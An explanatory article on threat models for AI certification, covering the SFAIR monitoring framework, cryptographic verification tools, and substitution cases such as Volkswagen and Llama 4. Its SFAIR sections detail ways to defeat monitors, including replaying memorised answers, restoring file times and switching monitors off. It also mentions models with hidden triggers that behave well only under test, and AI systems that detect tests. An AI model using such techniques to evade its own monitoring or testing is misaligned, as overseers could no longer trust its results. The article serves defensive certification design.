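# Threat modelling for AI certification systems

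## Certification systems, attackers and the three security goals

An AI certification system consists of the people, rules, software and records involved in testing an AI system, certifying it, and checking after deployment that it still qualifies. Governments have run similar schemes for aircraft and medicines for decades. AI has a few voluntary labels, such as the Swiss Digital Trust Label. Researchers have also published more demanding designs, but most are still proposals or prototypes.

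The case for certifying AI is that buyers cannot judge its quality themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the market to George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a well-made AI system from a poor one discount every seller's claims equally, so a careful firm earns nothing extra for its work. An independent certificate helps buyers tell the difference. But once hospitals and banks choose products by certificate, a false certificate is worth money, and so is the ability to undermine a competitor's certificate. Defending a certification system therefore requires a threat model, which sets out what needs protecting, from whom, what capabilities the attackers are assumed to have, and what the model leaves out.

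### The life of a certificate

Suppose a company has built an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and wants to sell it to hospitals. The company, called the provider, applies to a certifier, which runs the tests and issues the certificate. The certifier may be the regulator, the public authority that sets the requirements and can grant, suspend or withdraw permission. It may also be private. RAND, the American research institute, sketches two government-run regimes for AI security, as well as an industry consortium that certifies firms.

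The first step in certification is submission. In *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the provider submits the AI system, test data and documentation, and the regulator keeps a copy of the approved version for later comparison. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on American aircraft certification, gives the regulator full access to the trained model. Under both designs, the certifier holds the provider's most valuable secret, the AI system itself.

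Next, under *Certified Safe*, the provider itself tests the model against a list of requirements that it has worked out with the regulator. The regulator repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without revealing which ones, and over the years builds up private tests that no applicant has seen. If the results hold up, the certifier signs a certificate and enters it in a register. The certificate covers one model under stated conditions, and any deployment outside those conditions is illegal.

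Deployment adds a fourth party, the cloud host, which owns and runs the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that the host help regulate AI by securing the model, collecting selected data about its customers' activity, checking who they are, and reporting violations or cutting off their computing power. When the proposal appeared, there was no formal certification process for the hosts themselves. In Elahi and colleagues' design, the regulator installs a monitor on the host's machine to detect unauthorised changes. The hospital, which is the user in this example, can only look up the certificate, even though its patients' data is inside someone else's system.

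A test before release captures a single moment, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, but models drift and people use them in ways nobody foresaw, so checks continue after release. Elahi and colleagues have the regulator send fresh test inputs to the deployed system and compare its scores with those of the preserved copy; *Certified Safe* adds incident reports and inspections. A certificate may also be revoked, meaning withdrawn before it expires. The aviation precedent is the Boeing 737-9 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration grounded until inspectors had examined the planes. A grounded aircraft is easy to see, but a revoked AI system stops only if the provider or the host switches it off, or if the hospital learns of the revocation and acts on it.

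### What there is to steal, forge or break

Six assets recur in almost every design.

| Asset | Who usually holds it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learned in training, in effect the model itself) | Provider, cloud host's machines, often the certifier | Run or sell a copy of the product |
| Unused test questions | Certifier | Prepare a model for the exam |
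| Vulnerability findings | Certifier and provider | Exploit weaknesses before the provider repairs them |
| Signing keys | Certifier; also the chips that sign test reports | Issue false documents that pass every check |
| Certificate register | Certifier or regulator | Insert a false entry, or hide a revocation |
| Monitoring logs | Monitor on the host's machine, regulator | Erase the trace of a forbidden change |

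Certification itself creates part of this danger. A certifier that tests every medical AI system in a country also knows the weaknesses of them all. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an agency with such access becomes a target even if it never misuses that access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats access for outside testers as a security risk in its own right, with theft and manipulation of the model among the dangers.

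### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harms under three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard American definitions. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity is its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is the disruption of access to it or its use.

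For a certification system, confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access secrets such as weights and unused test questions. If an employee of the certifier sells next year's questions to a provider, the provider's next score is worthless, even though nobody has altered a record.

Integrity means that test results, certificates and logs are true and unaltered, and that they refer to the system actually deployed. Protecting files from tampering does not ensure the last condition. For example, a provider could pass the test with one model and then serve hospitals with a cheaper one. The certificate would then be false, even though no document had been modified and every signature was still valid.

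Availability means that testing, monitoring, certificate checks and withdrawal work when someone needs them. An attacker who takes the register offline on the day a certificate is withdrawn keeps hospitals from learning of the withdrawal. The designers must decide in advance whether the AI system keeps running (fails open) or stops (fails closed) when a check cannot finish.

The three goals matter to different degrees for different assets. For every type of information, NIST has agencies rate the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high, and then gives the whole system the highest rating among its parts. In one of its examples, public information rates low for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. Similarly, a certificate register needs little confidentiality because anyone may read it, but it must be protected against forgery. Unused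 test questions need strong confidentiality because a single leak makes them permanently unusable.

Research on attacks against AI products also uses the terms confidentiality, integrity and availability, but for different harms. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) classes poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to degrade a model, as an attack on availability. It classes evasion, in which a doctored input produces a wrong answer, as an attack on integrity, and copying a model through its answers as an attack on confidentiality. If someone doctors a patient record so that the AI system ranks a dying patient last, the product has failed, but the test results, register and logs may all be sound. Forging a certificate, by contrast, does not change the product. Some attacks corrupt both the product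 and the certificate, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model behave well only under test.

### What a threat model asks

Grosse and colleagues describe an attacker by knowledge (what the attacker can see), capabilities (what the attacker can change) and goal. A complete description for a certification system might read: "A technician at the cloud host can restart machines and read their disks, does not have the certifier's signing key, and wants to sell the weights. Attackers who can take a processor apart are out of scope." The exclusion is as important as the rest because readers need to know where the promised protection ends.

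Elahi and colleagues, citing a recommendation from Grosse's group, call their threat model "practical and conservative", although those two aims tend to conflict.

A practical threat model gives attackers the access that people in their position really have. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks. All six attacks they studied were possible in some real settings, but researchers had often assumed more access than attackers would have. About three quarters of respondents gave outsiders no access to the AI model. Evasion attacks that required full access to the model were feasible against 4.1% of respondents, compared with 34.6% for those that did not. Most published techniques for copying a model needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but few real systems had limits in that range. Respondents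 tended to allow either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number.

Those figures apply to outsiders, not to the provider, who has the weights and training data and can query the model without limit. A practical threat model for certification has to assume the provider has this access.

A conservative assumption is one that assumes a stronger attacker when the evidence is unclear. The survey supports this caution because its answers are self-reported and cover only the channels that respondents knew about, and Grosse and colleagues accept that the real threat may be higher. For example, if nobody has established whether the host's staff can read the monitor's memory, the conservative assumption is that they can. Relying only on conservative assumptions, however, leads to an all-powerful attacker against whom no affordable defence works. It is therefore sensible to base assumptions on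 evidence where somebody has gathered it, and to use conservative ones for the remaining questions.

### Why the certified party is a suspect

In ordinary product security, the maker and the customer both want the product to resist attack by outsiders. In certification, the provider can itself be the adversary, because it gains from a pass whether or not the product has earned one, and it supplies much of the evidence. *Certified Safe* lists motives for reporting false results: the model may be unsafe, the applicant may want overwhelming evidence for a quick approval, or some results may be embarrassing. The proposal also warns that a firm could deploy an entirely different model from the one the regulator approved. The provider can do all this without a break-in because it already has legitimate control of the model being tested.

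Elahi and colleagues assume a provider that wants to evade the rules and keep its certificate, so it must cheat covertly and keep the AI system recognisable as the one on file. Such a provider is more likely to attempt quiet substitution than open sabotage. Because it could lose its certificate, surprise inspections and a good chance of detection should deter it far more than a foreign hacker, who has no certificate to lose.

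The provider can also be a victim. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a prototype environment for regulatory testing, is designed to protect model weights from the regulators who examine the model. No party in the system should be trusted by default. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that certifiers can fall under the influence of the industry they judge, and the most capable AI systems increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour.

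### Tools for parties that do not trust each other

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring gives a regulator a report of what happened, and verification shows that the report is true. Most verification relies on seven tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. If the certifier records the hash of the approved weights and the provider later changes a single number in them, the new hash will not match. But checking a file's hash does not show whether a server is using that file to answer the hospital.

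A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a key. The certifier signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This lets a hospital confirm that a certificate came from the certifier and that nobody has changed its expiry date. A thief who copies the private key can sign false certificates that pass the same check.

A commitment lets a party fix a message now and reveal it later. To commit to a message *m*, the party picks a long random number *r* and publishes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*). Readers learn nothing useful from *c*, and the party cannot later produce a different message that fits it. Without the random number, anyone could uncover a message that is easy to guess, such as "pass" or "fail", by hashing each possibility and seeing which matched. A certifier might commit to its test questions before the provider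 submits a model, then reveal the questions and *r* afterwards to prove that it did not tailor the questions to that applicant.

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a colour-blind examiner has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again, and asks someone with normal colour vision whether she swapped them. Someone who saw no difference would guess right half the time, so they would get twenty correct answers in a row less than once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the examiner is convinced that the balls differ, but she hasn't learned which is red. Similarly, a provider could prove that the model behind a commitment reached a certain test score while keeping its weights secret. The main obstacle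 is the computation required, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls prohibitive, preferring hardware instead.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's other software and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), even from the hardware's owner. Phones use TEEs to check fingerprints. Encryption has long protected data in storage and in transit, and a TEE also protects it during processing. A certifier can therefore run secret questions against a secret model on a rented machine. O'Gara and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the regulator never sees the model and the machine's operator never sees the test. *Beyond Training* reports that in September 2026 neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered this protection to customers who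 used models through their standard interfaces.

Remote attestation lets a distant party find out what code a TEE has loaded. The chip hashes the code and signs the hash with a private key that should never leave the hardware. A certifier can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the monitor it approved, without visiting the data centre. A valid attestation identifies the code but does not establish that the code is any good or that its inputs are genuine, so Duddu and colleagues hold that running a model inside a TEE is insufficient without separate checks on what the model does.

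The seventh tool, the transparency log, is a public record that people can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The software combines the hashes of all entries into a single value, so anyone who kept an earlier value can detect a deletion or edit. If a certifier logs every certificate and revocation, it cannot secretly erase an embarrassing approval. A false certificate can still enter the log, but the provider, its rivals and the regulator can all find it. The operator could also show one version of the log to a hospital and another to the regulator, so readers need to compare their values.

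## The SFAIR framework and its four threat actors

In the Secure Framework for AI Regulation (SFAIR), designed by Elahi and colleagues, the regulator keeps a copy of the approved AI system and installs a monitor on the cloud host's machine. The researchers built a prototype, published its source code, and wrote a threat model for the regulator's own testing tools. They also compared SFAIR with five existing tools for monitoring deployed AI, including some from Amazon and Google, and reported that the makers of all five had left security out of their designs.

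The idea comes from the licensing of human professionals, who pass an exam before they start work. SFAIR repeats the exam for as long as the AI system is in use. If the deployed system's results match the stored copy's, the regulator concludes that the system is still fit to hold its certificate. Elahi and colleagues call this the temporal self-replacement test.

### The four actors

The first threat actor is the AI system itself, which Elahi and colleagues call "compromised AI". A system that passed every test before release may behave differently afterwards because its surroundings have changed or someone has tampered with it. It can be dangerous without having a motive. It may break the law, develop abilities nobody intended, or interfere with the regulator's tools. The most specific ability they give it is memory. A system that has stored its old answers can repeat them when it is asked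 the same question again, which hides how it now behaves on everything else. They set no upper limit on its other abilities.

The AI provider has the most access because it develops, deploys, runs and maintains the system, although it rents the machines. It may want to release new features before its rivals, without waiting for the regulator to examine them, or it may have worse intentions. Because the tests recur, the provider gains if it can predict the next one and run a substitute model between tests. It may also try to guess the questions and replay answers it generated earlier. It wants to keep the certificate, so it can use only covert methods that preserve the system's identity.

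The cloud provider has physical access to the machines and can observe how the AI system behaves. It may also be a competitor. Amazon and Google both rent out computing power and build AI, so either could gain from disrupting a test and damaging a customer's reputation. A hostile provider might also break into the AI system and alter it. Even a well-meaning provider can let outsiders in through careless configuration.

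Those outsiders are the fourth actor, "independent malicious entities" such as hackers and hacktivists. They attack for money or to show contempt for governments and their rules. They have experience with critical infrastructure and can find software flaws, particularly errors in how programs handle memory. They have no physical access to the regulator's machines or the host's, and Elahi and colleagues assume they cannot exploit hardware flaws. This description fits a criminal group better than a well-funded intelligence service.

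### What the threat model leaves out

SFAIR's threat model excludes four kinds of attack:

- side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as a chip's timing or power use
- sophisticated physical attacks
- tampering with hardware before delivery
- attacks on availability

Elahi and colleagues describe these exclusions as consistent with the usual assumptions for TEEs, and cite the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The consortium, an industry body, lists the last three as out of scope, but treats side channels as a shared responsibility of chip makers, other vendors and the developers who write the protected software. On that view, whoever builds SFAIR is partly responsible for protecting it against side channels. The consortium also keeps simpler physical attacks in scope, such as plugging a malicious device into a port,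 and warns that some attackers, including nation states, may not be put off by the cost of an attack.

Elahi and colleagues aim to be both "practical and conservative", a goal they take from the practitioner survey by Grosse and colleagues (number 34 in their reference list). They therefore mix their assumptions. SFAIR's threat model gives attackers considerable power by allowing for a malicious provider and a malicious host, but it assumes that outsiders cannot touch hardware.

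The survey covered only what outsiders can reach, so it cannot establish how much to assume about a hostile host. But it suggests that SFAIR's list of four threat actors is missing one, the supplier of a model that others retrain. Of the practitioners surveyed, 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further, and 88.8% used open-source code. Elahi and colleagues also expect some providers to retrain general-purpose AI systems. If the supplier had planted a hidden trigger in the original model, the stored copy would contain it too, and a comparison of the two copies would find no difference.

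### How the test works

SFAIR has two main parts, the monitor and the assessor. The assessor runs on the regulator's machine, where it chooses the questions, sends them out and compares the results.

A test begins with an identity check. The assessor gives 100 inputs to the stored copy and to the deployed system, and records the confidence score that each attaches to its answers. A string of 100 six-digit scores forms the system's signature. The assessor then measures how far apart the two signatures are, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. If *P* and *Q* are the two signatures, scaled so that each adds up to 1, and *M* is their average, the distance is

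JSD(*P*, *Q*) = √( ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*) )

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution differs from another. It is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) over all the entries. The result ranges from 0 for identical signatures to 1 for signatures with nothing in common. With only two inputs, signatures of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) would be about 0.085 apart. SFAIR accepts only 0, on the reasoning that two different AI systems are very unlikely to produce identical values. The assessor also stores the last ten signatures and draws new inputs if one recurs, so a stolen signature should be of no use in the next test.

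If the identity check succeeds, the assessor queries the monitor for changes. The monitor compares the creation and last-modified times of the AI system's files with those recorded at registration. It also tracks the versions of the operating system, programming language and software libraries. When it finds a difference, it logs it and alerts the assessor.

The exam covers four properties. Accuracy means giving the right answer, and fairness means doing so equally well for different groups of people. Efficiency means answering within a time limit, and robustness means that small changes to the input do not alter the answer. For each property, the system earns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail on each input. Its qualification score is the average of its four pass percentages. A system that passes 90 of 100 inputs for accuracy, 60 for fairness, 100 for efficiency and 70 for robustness scores 80.

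An average score can stay the same even when the individual properties change. If fairness rose to 80 and robustness fell to 50, the score would still be 80. SFAIR therefore also compares the two copies input by input and counts the cases where one passed and the other failed. This count, called the Hamming distance, would be at least 20 for each of the two properties in this example. Elahi and colleagues require it to be approximately zero but give no cut-off.

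To mark the answers without human help, the assessor reads the correct answer from the name of the folder that holds the input. A photograph in the "women" folder must show a woman. This is easy for a question with two possible answers, but for an AI system that ranks emergency patients, doctors would first have to agree on the right ranking for every test case. A file's full name would also reveal the answer, because it includes the folder name, so the assessor replaces the names with random masks.

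The assessor draws its inputs at random and picks a random time for the next test, within a maximum interval that the regulator sets. SFAIR runs the assessor and the monitor in separate encrypted virtual machines, and the assessor's machine also protects the stored copy of the AI system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one server can run many of them under the control of a program called the hypervisor. SFAIR uses an AMD processor feature called SEV-ES, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory and also encrypts its processor state whenever the hypervisor takes over.

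| Threat | Who might carry it out | SFAIR's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Running a substitute model between tests | AI provider | Random test times, identity check, monitoring of file times |
| Guessing questions or replaying old answers | AI provider, compromised AI, outsiders | Random inputs, masked file names, a new signature for each test |
| Reading or altering messages between assessor and monitor | Outsiders | Encrypted connection |
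| Spying on or corrupting the assessor or monitor through the host's software | Cloud provider, or an intruder who has taken over its machine | Encrypted virtual machines |
| Changing how the AI system behaves after approval | Any of the four | Detection only, through score comparison and alerts |

Elahi and colleagues acknowledge the limit in the last row, which is that SFAIR can reveal that someone has altered the AI system but cannot prevent it. They also recommend regular audits.

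### What the experiments measured

Elahi and colleagues tested the prototype on an open-source program that finds faces in photographs and classifies them as male or female. They chose it because they consider gender detection a high-risk, regulated use of AI. The test photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection. The assessor had a pool of 500 inputs for each property, and each run used 100 of them.

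In the first 500 runs, nobody had altered the deployed program. Its scores ranged from 77.50 to 82, with a mean of 79.83, and the stored copy's scores had the same range and mean, as expected when identical classifiers receive identical photographs. The program consistently did poorly on fairness and robustness, but it passed every time because the stored copy did equally poorly. Passing shows only that a system has not changed since approval. The regulator's earlier examination has to establish that the system deserved approval, and Elahi and colleagues assume that this examination was thorough.

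For the next 500 runs, they retrained the program on its original images plus 5% more. The deployed version now had a mean score of 90.06, against 79.72 for the stored copy. Even the deployed version's worst score, 87.75, was higher than the stored copy's best, 82.50. SFAIR counted all 500 runs as failures.

The altered program failed because it scored higher than before. SFAIR detects change, whether or not the change is harmful, so a provider that repaired a dangerous fault without telling the regulator would also fail. Elahi and colleagues reasonably treat the higher scores as a warning of unauthorised retraining. The extra training images came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the same collection as the test photographs, which they had originally chosen because the program had not trained on it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from familiarity with the collection, which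 a regulator would also want to know. The experiment did not include a version that had become worse or one that had changed only slightly.

In normal use, SFAIR stops when the identity check fails, so it would never have scored the retrained program. Elahi and colleagues switched the check off for the failing runs to imitate a provider that changes its system while preserving its identity. These runs show what the score would catch if the identity check had missed the change. In more than 1,500 separate experiments with altered and unaltered versions, they found that the identity check worked.

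Elahi and colleagues justify the choice of 100 inputs by citing research in which 100 ordinary inputs were enough to reveal distinct AI behaviour with 92% confidence. But the cited paper, *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022), addresses a different question, which is how to identify the image classifier running behind an interface. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer tested their method on more than 1,000 versions of 35 known models. When the hidden model was one they already had on file, they could often recognise it from fewer than three images.

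Recognising a model is much easier than measuring how good it is. A system that is right 80% of the time could easily score between 72 and 88 on a random set of 100 questions. This variation matters less for SFAIR's main comparison, because both copies answer the same questions and luck affects them equally, but it matters a great deal if the regulator uses those 100 questions to decide whether a system is accurate or fair enough in the first place.

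Encrypting the virtual machines raised the average execution time by only about 0.8%, from 92.71 to 93.46, across 500 runs with encryption and 500 without. The test used a small classifier in a virtual machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, so it is weak evidence of how much encryption would slow a large language model.

Elahi and colleagues tested the monitor by replacing the approved model with an unregistered one and by changing the version of the software that hosted it. The monitor raised an alert every time. They support the defences against guessing, eavesdropping and a hostile host mainly with argument, since none of the experiments involved an adversary trying to defeat them.

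### Gaps in the threat model

Elahi and colleagues set out to identify threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but then exclude attacks on availability. This leaves out much of what their own threat actors want to do. Their cloud provider may want to disrupt testing, and their hacktivists want to disrupt the regulator's operations. The simplest way for either to do this is to prevent the test from running.

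TEEs do not prevent a host from switching the monitor off. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that current hardware does not address such attacks and suggests that service providers may offer protection, but SFAIR treats the service provider as a possible attacker. The chip maker AMD (2020) also states that a malicious hypervisor can always refuse to run a virtual machine. SFAIR's threat model therefore does not cover this attack, and the regulator needs a separate rule for what happens when the monitor's reports stop arriving.

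SFAIR does not list the regulator as a threat actor. It assumes that the regulator has the necessary expertise, has examined each AI system thoroughly, and maintains a suitable collection of test inputs. The regulator also holds a working copy of every system it has approved. The encrypted virtual machine gives these copies some protection against malware on the regulator's server, but the regulator's own staff operate the assessor. An employee could sell a model, leak the test inputs, or move a photograph to the wrong folder so that a correct answer counts as a mistake. A thief who broke in could steal many competing companies' systems at once. SFAIR gives providers no way to check what the regulator does with their models.

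SFAIR is designed partly to free regulators from dependence on commercial firms, which might have conflicts of interest. It removes the need for a commercial monitoring service, but the regulator still depends on AMD. When a virtual machine starts, an AMD chip checks that nobody has tampered with it, and Elahi and colleagues rely on AMD's assurance that the check is correct.

The prototype's version of AMD's technology also does not fit the threat model. AMD designed SEV-ES for a hypervisor that is "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it may contain bugs but is not trying to attack the virtual machines it runs. SFAIR's cloud provider, however, may be malicious. Encryption prevents such a host from reading the monitor's memory, but the host can still corrupt the memory or replace it with an older encrypted copy. Elahi and colleagues write that the encryption blocks such replay attacks, whereas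 AMD presents protection against them as an addition in its later version, SEV-SNP. Elahi and colleagues used SEV-ES because it was the hardware they had, and they recommend SEV-SNP for future versions. That would close this gap, although AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* rules out a fix for one reported physical attack because the attack falls outside the company's threat model.

A simpler weakness is that the monitor records file times, which a person who controls the machine can usually restore after altering a file. A hash of the model's weights would be much harder to fake. Elahi and colleagues also describe the second virtual machine as protection for the monitor, not for the deployed AI system. If the AI system runs outside that virtual machine, the monitor has to rely on information from software that the host controls.

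### How quickly the questions run out

SFAIR defends against guessing by making the number of possible input sets and signatures very large. There are about 2 × 10¹⁰⁷ ways to choose 100 inputs from a pool of 500, so nobody is going to guess the whole set in advance. A signature made up of 100 six-digit numbers has 10⁶⁰⁰ possible values.

A provider does not need to guess either of them. It has the approved model, so it can compute the correct signature for any inputs. It also operates the deployed system, so it can keep every test input. Masking removes a photograph's name but leaves the image unchanged, so the provider can easily recognise it the next time.

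If each run draws 100 of the pool's 500 inputs at random, the provider will have seen about 89% of the pool, on average, after ten independent runs. Each run leaves out any particular input with a probability of 0.8, so the chance that an input is still unseen after ten runs is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107.

| Test runs completed | Share of the pool already seen | Inputs still unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 400 |
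| 3 | 49% | 256 |
| 5 | 67% | 164 |
| 10 | 89% | 54 |
| 20 | 99% | 6 |

In the eleventh run, about 89 of the 100 questions will be familiar. A regulator that tests once a week reaches its eleventh run in less than three months. From then on, a provider could prepare a system that does well on the familiar questions and worse on everyone else's data. The compromised AI in SFAIR's threat model, which memorises its old answers, also benefits from repeated questions.

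SFAIR's rules against repetition do not prevent this. The assessor rejects a signature or a set of masks that matches one of the last ten, a policy that Elahi and colleagues borrowed from rules against reusing passwords. But two tests can share many inputs and still count as different. On average, any two runs share 20 of their 100 inputs.

A larger pool reduces the share of inputs that the provider sees. With 5,000 inputs per property, the provider would have seen about 18% of them after ten runs, and with 50,000 about 2%. The regulator could also retire every input after one use, which would require 400 new inputs per test for the four properties, or 20,800 a year for weekly tests. Either approach requires the inputs to be secret from the start. The prototype's photographs came from a public collection, so a real provider could have had them all before the first test. It would also have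 any test data that it submitted with its application.

### Identity checks for language models

SFAIR's identity check requires a distance of exactly zero. This works for a fixed image classifier, which should return the same confidence score whenever it receives the same photograph under the same conditions. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. If the regulator applied this check to a language model, an honest provider would fail.

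Even Maho and colleagues, whose work SFAIR cites, accept any distance below a threshold instead of requiring an exact match, so that they can recognise a classifier after someone has compressed it or adjusted its weights. They choose the threshold to limit how often they name the wrong model, and admit that they cannot guarantee how often they will miss the right one.

A language model's outputs can vary for reasons other than chance. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on checking which language model is behind a commercial service, honest providers run the same model with different settings for randomness and repetition, and with different hidden instructions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), another paper on identifying language models, cites earlier research which found that simple comparisons of outputs fail because of such harmless variation.

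Researchers have therefore turned to statistical tests. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor collects one answer to each question from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model, then works out where the service's answer ranks among the others. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. SFAIR's regulator already has the trusted copy this method requires. *KBF* (2026) instead asks for numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows, where different models tend to give different answers. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main experiments and never rejected a genuine model.

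*API-TAIL* examines how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. Changing the settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual under any setting. The method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a service secretly sent 10% of its requests to another model, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

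These results are good enough to justify an investigation, but probably not to withdraw a certificate automatically. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an honest provider tested weekly would fail three or four times a year. Repeating a failed test would help if the alarm was due to chance, but not if it came from an unusual setting that the provider uses all the time. Any tolerance for honest variation also gives a dishonest provider some room to make changes.

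The rest of SFAIR's exam would need similar adjustments. A language model may pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the number of differences between the two copies will rarely be close to zero. The regulator could first test the stored copy against itself to measure how much its results normally vary, then check whether the deployed system's results differ from the stored copy's by more than that.

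Elahi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is difficult to use with very large AI systems, because the regulator may not be able to maintain a working copy. They suggest testing such a system once and comparing later results with the recorded scores. But they warn that this makes guessing and replay easier, particularly with large language models, since the same questions must be reused each time.

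## Providers that show the test a different product: Volkswagen and swapped AI models

A provider can keep a certificate it no longer deserves by giving the tester one product and its customers another. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars for about seven years. Nobody has documented an equally clear case in AI, partly because few AI systems are certified. But in 2025 the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a public ranking differed from the one it released, and researchers keep finding hosted models that behave differently from the models advertised.

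### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the United States, carmakers must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their cars meet federal emission standards. Every car sold there needs a certificate of conformity from the agency, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level on the road. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels recognised an official test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test.

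Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of these cars in the United States since 2008, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The EPA first formally accused the company on 18 September 2015, over four-cylinder cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The agency's later list of affected models extends to model year 2016.

The certification test did not expose the deception. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured unexpectedly high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they found the excess in older and newer cars with two different exhaust-cleaning technologies, which made a single faulty part an unlikely explanation. After these measurements raised suspicion, EPA and the California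 regulator found the software.

When the case became public, DW's *Volkswagen accused of evading clean air standards* reported possible American penalties of up to $18 billion, or roughly $37,000 per car. This was an early estimate of the maximum fine, not the amount the company eventually paid. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that the EPA also wrote to carmakers that it was adding checks for such software to its own testing.

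Volkswagen had no need to forge anything. The laboratory readings were real, but they described a car that nobody drove.

### The Llama 4 model on LMArena

LMArena ranks AI models using votes from people who put a question to two models and choose the better answer. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the ranking included a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was a different version from the Maverick model that the public could download.

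After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what LMArena expected. In the comparisons, the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena changed its policy and ranked the released version too. The released version finished below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AI News reported.

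Meta had a reasonable defence. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. According to heise online, however, Meta gave no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model. LMArena publicly complained that Meta had not been clear enough, but did not accuse it of concealing the customisation.

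This makes the Llama 4 case much milder than Volkswagen's. Meta broke no law and had no certificate at stake. For a certifier, the dispute mainly shows the danger of vague rules. A rule requiring the provider to submit exactly what it will deploy, identified by a hash of the weights, would have been unambiguous. LMArena could also correct its ranking easily because Meta had published the weights of the released model. A certifier has no such copy of a model that stays on the provider's servers unless it has kept one.

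### Hosted models that differ from the label

Most customers don't have a copy of the AI model they pay for. They send requests to an endpoint, an internet address where a company's servers receive the requests and return answers. The company also says which model produced them.

Unofficial resellers have the worst record. In late 2025, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three resellers (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026). They compared the answers with a library of known models, and at 11 endpoints (45.83%) the closest match was a model other than the one advertised. In a trial where they knew which model was running, the method wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no swap and missed 5% of swaps, so error alone is unlikely to explain the result. One reseller charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open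 model. However, some apparent substitutes were newer or more capable than the advertised model, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know what the resellers intended.

Their results also show why a certifier needs to test both identity and performance. All three resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on Google's own service to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut the amount of reasoning it could do. A performance test alone can also fail to detect a substituted model. On a set of difficult science questions, one reseller's apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini scored 42.93%, against 44.61% for the real model. A clear gap appeared only on competition mathematics, where the substitute scored 3.33% and the real model scored 14.44%.

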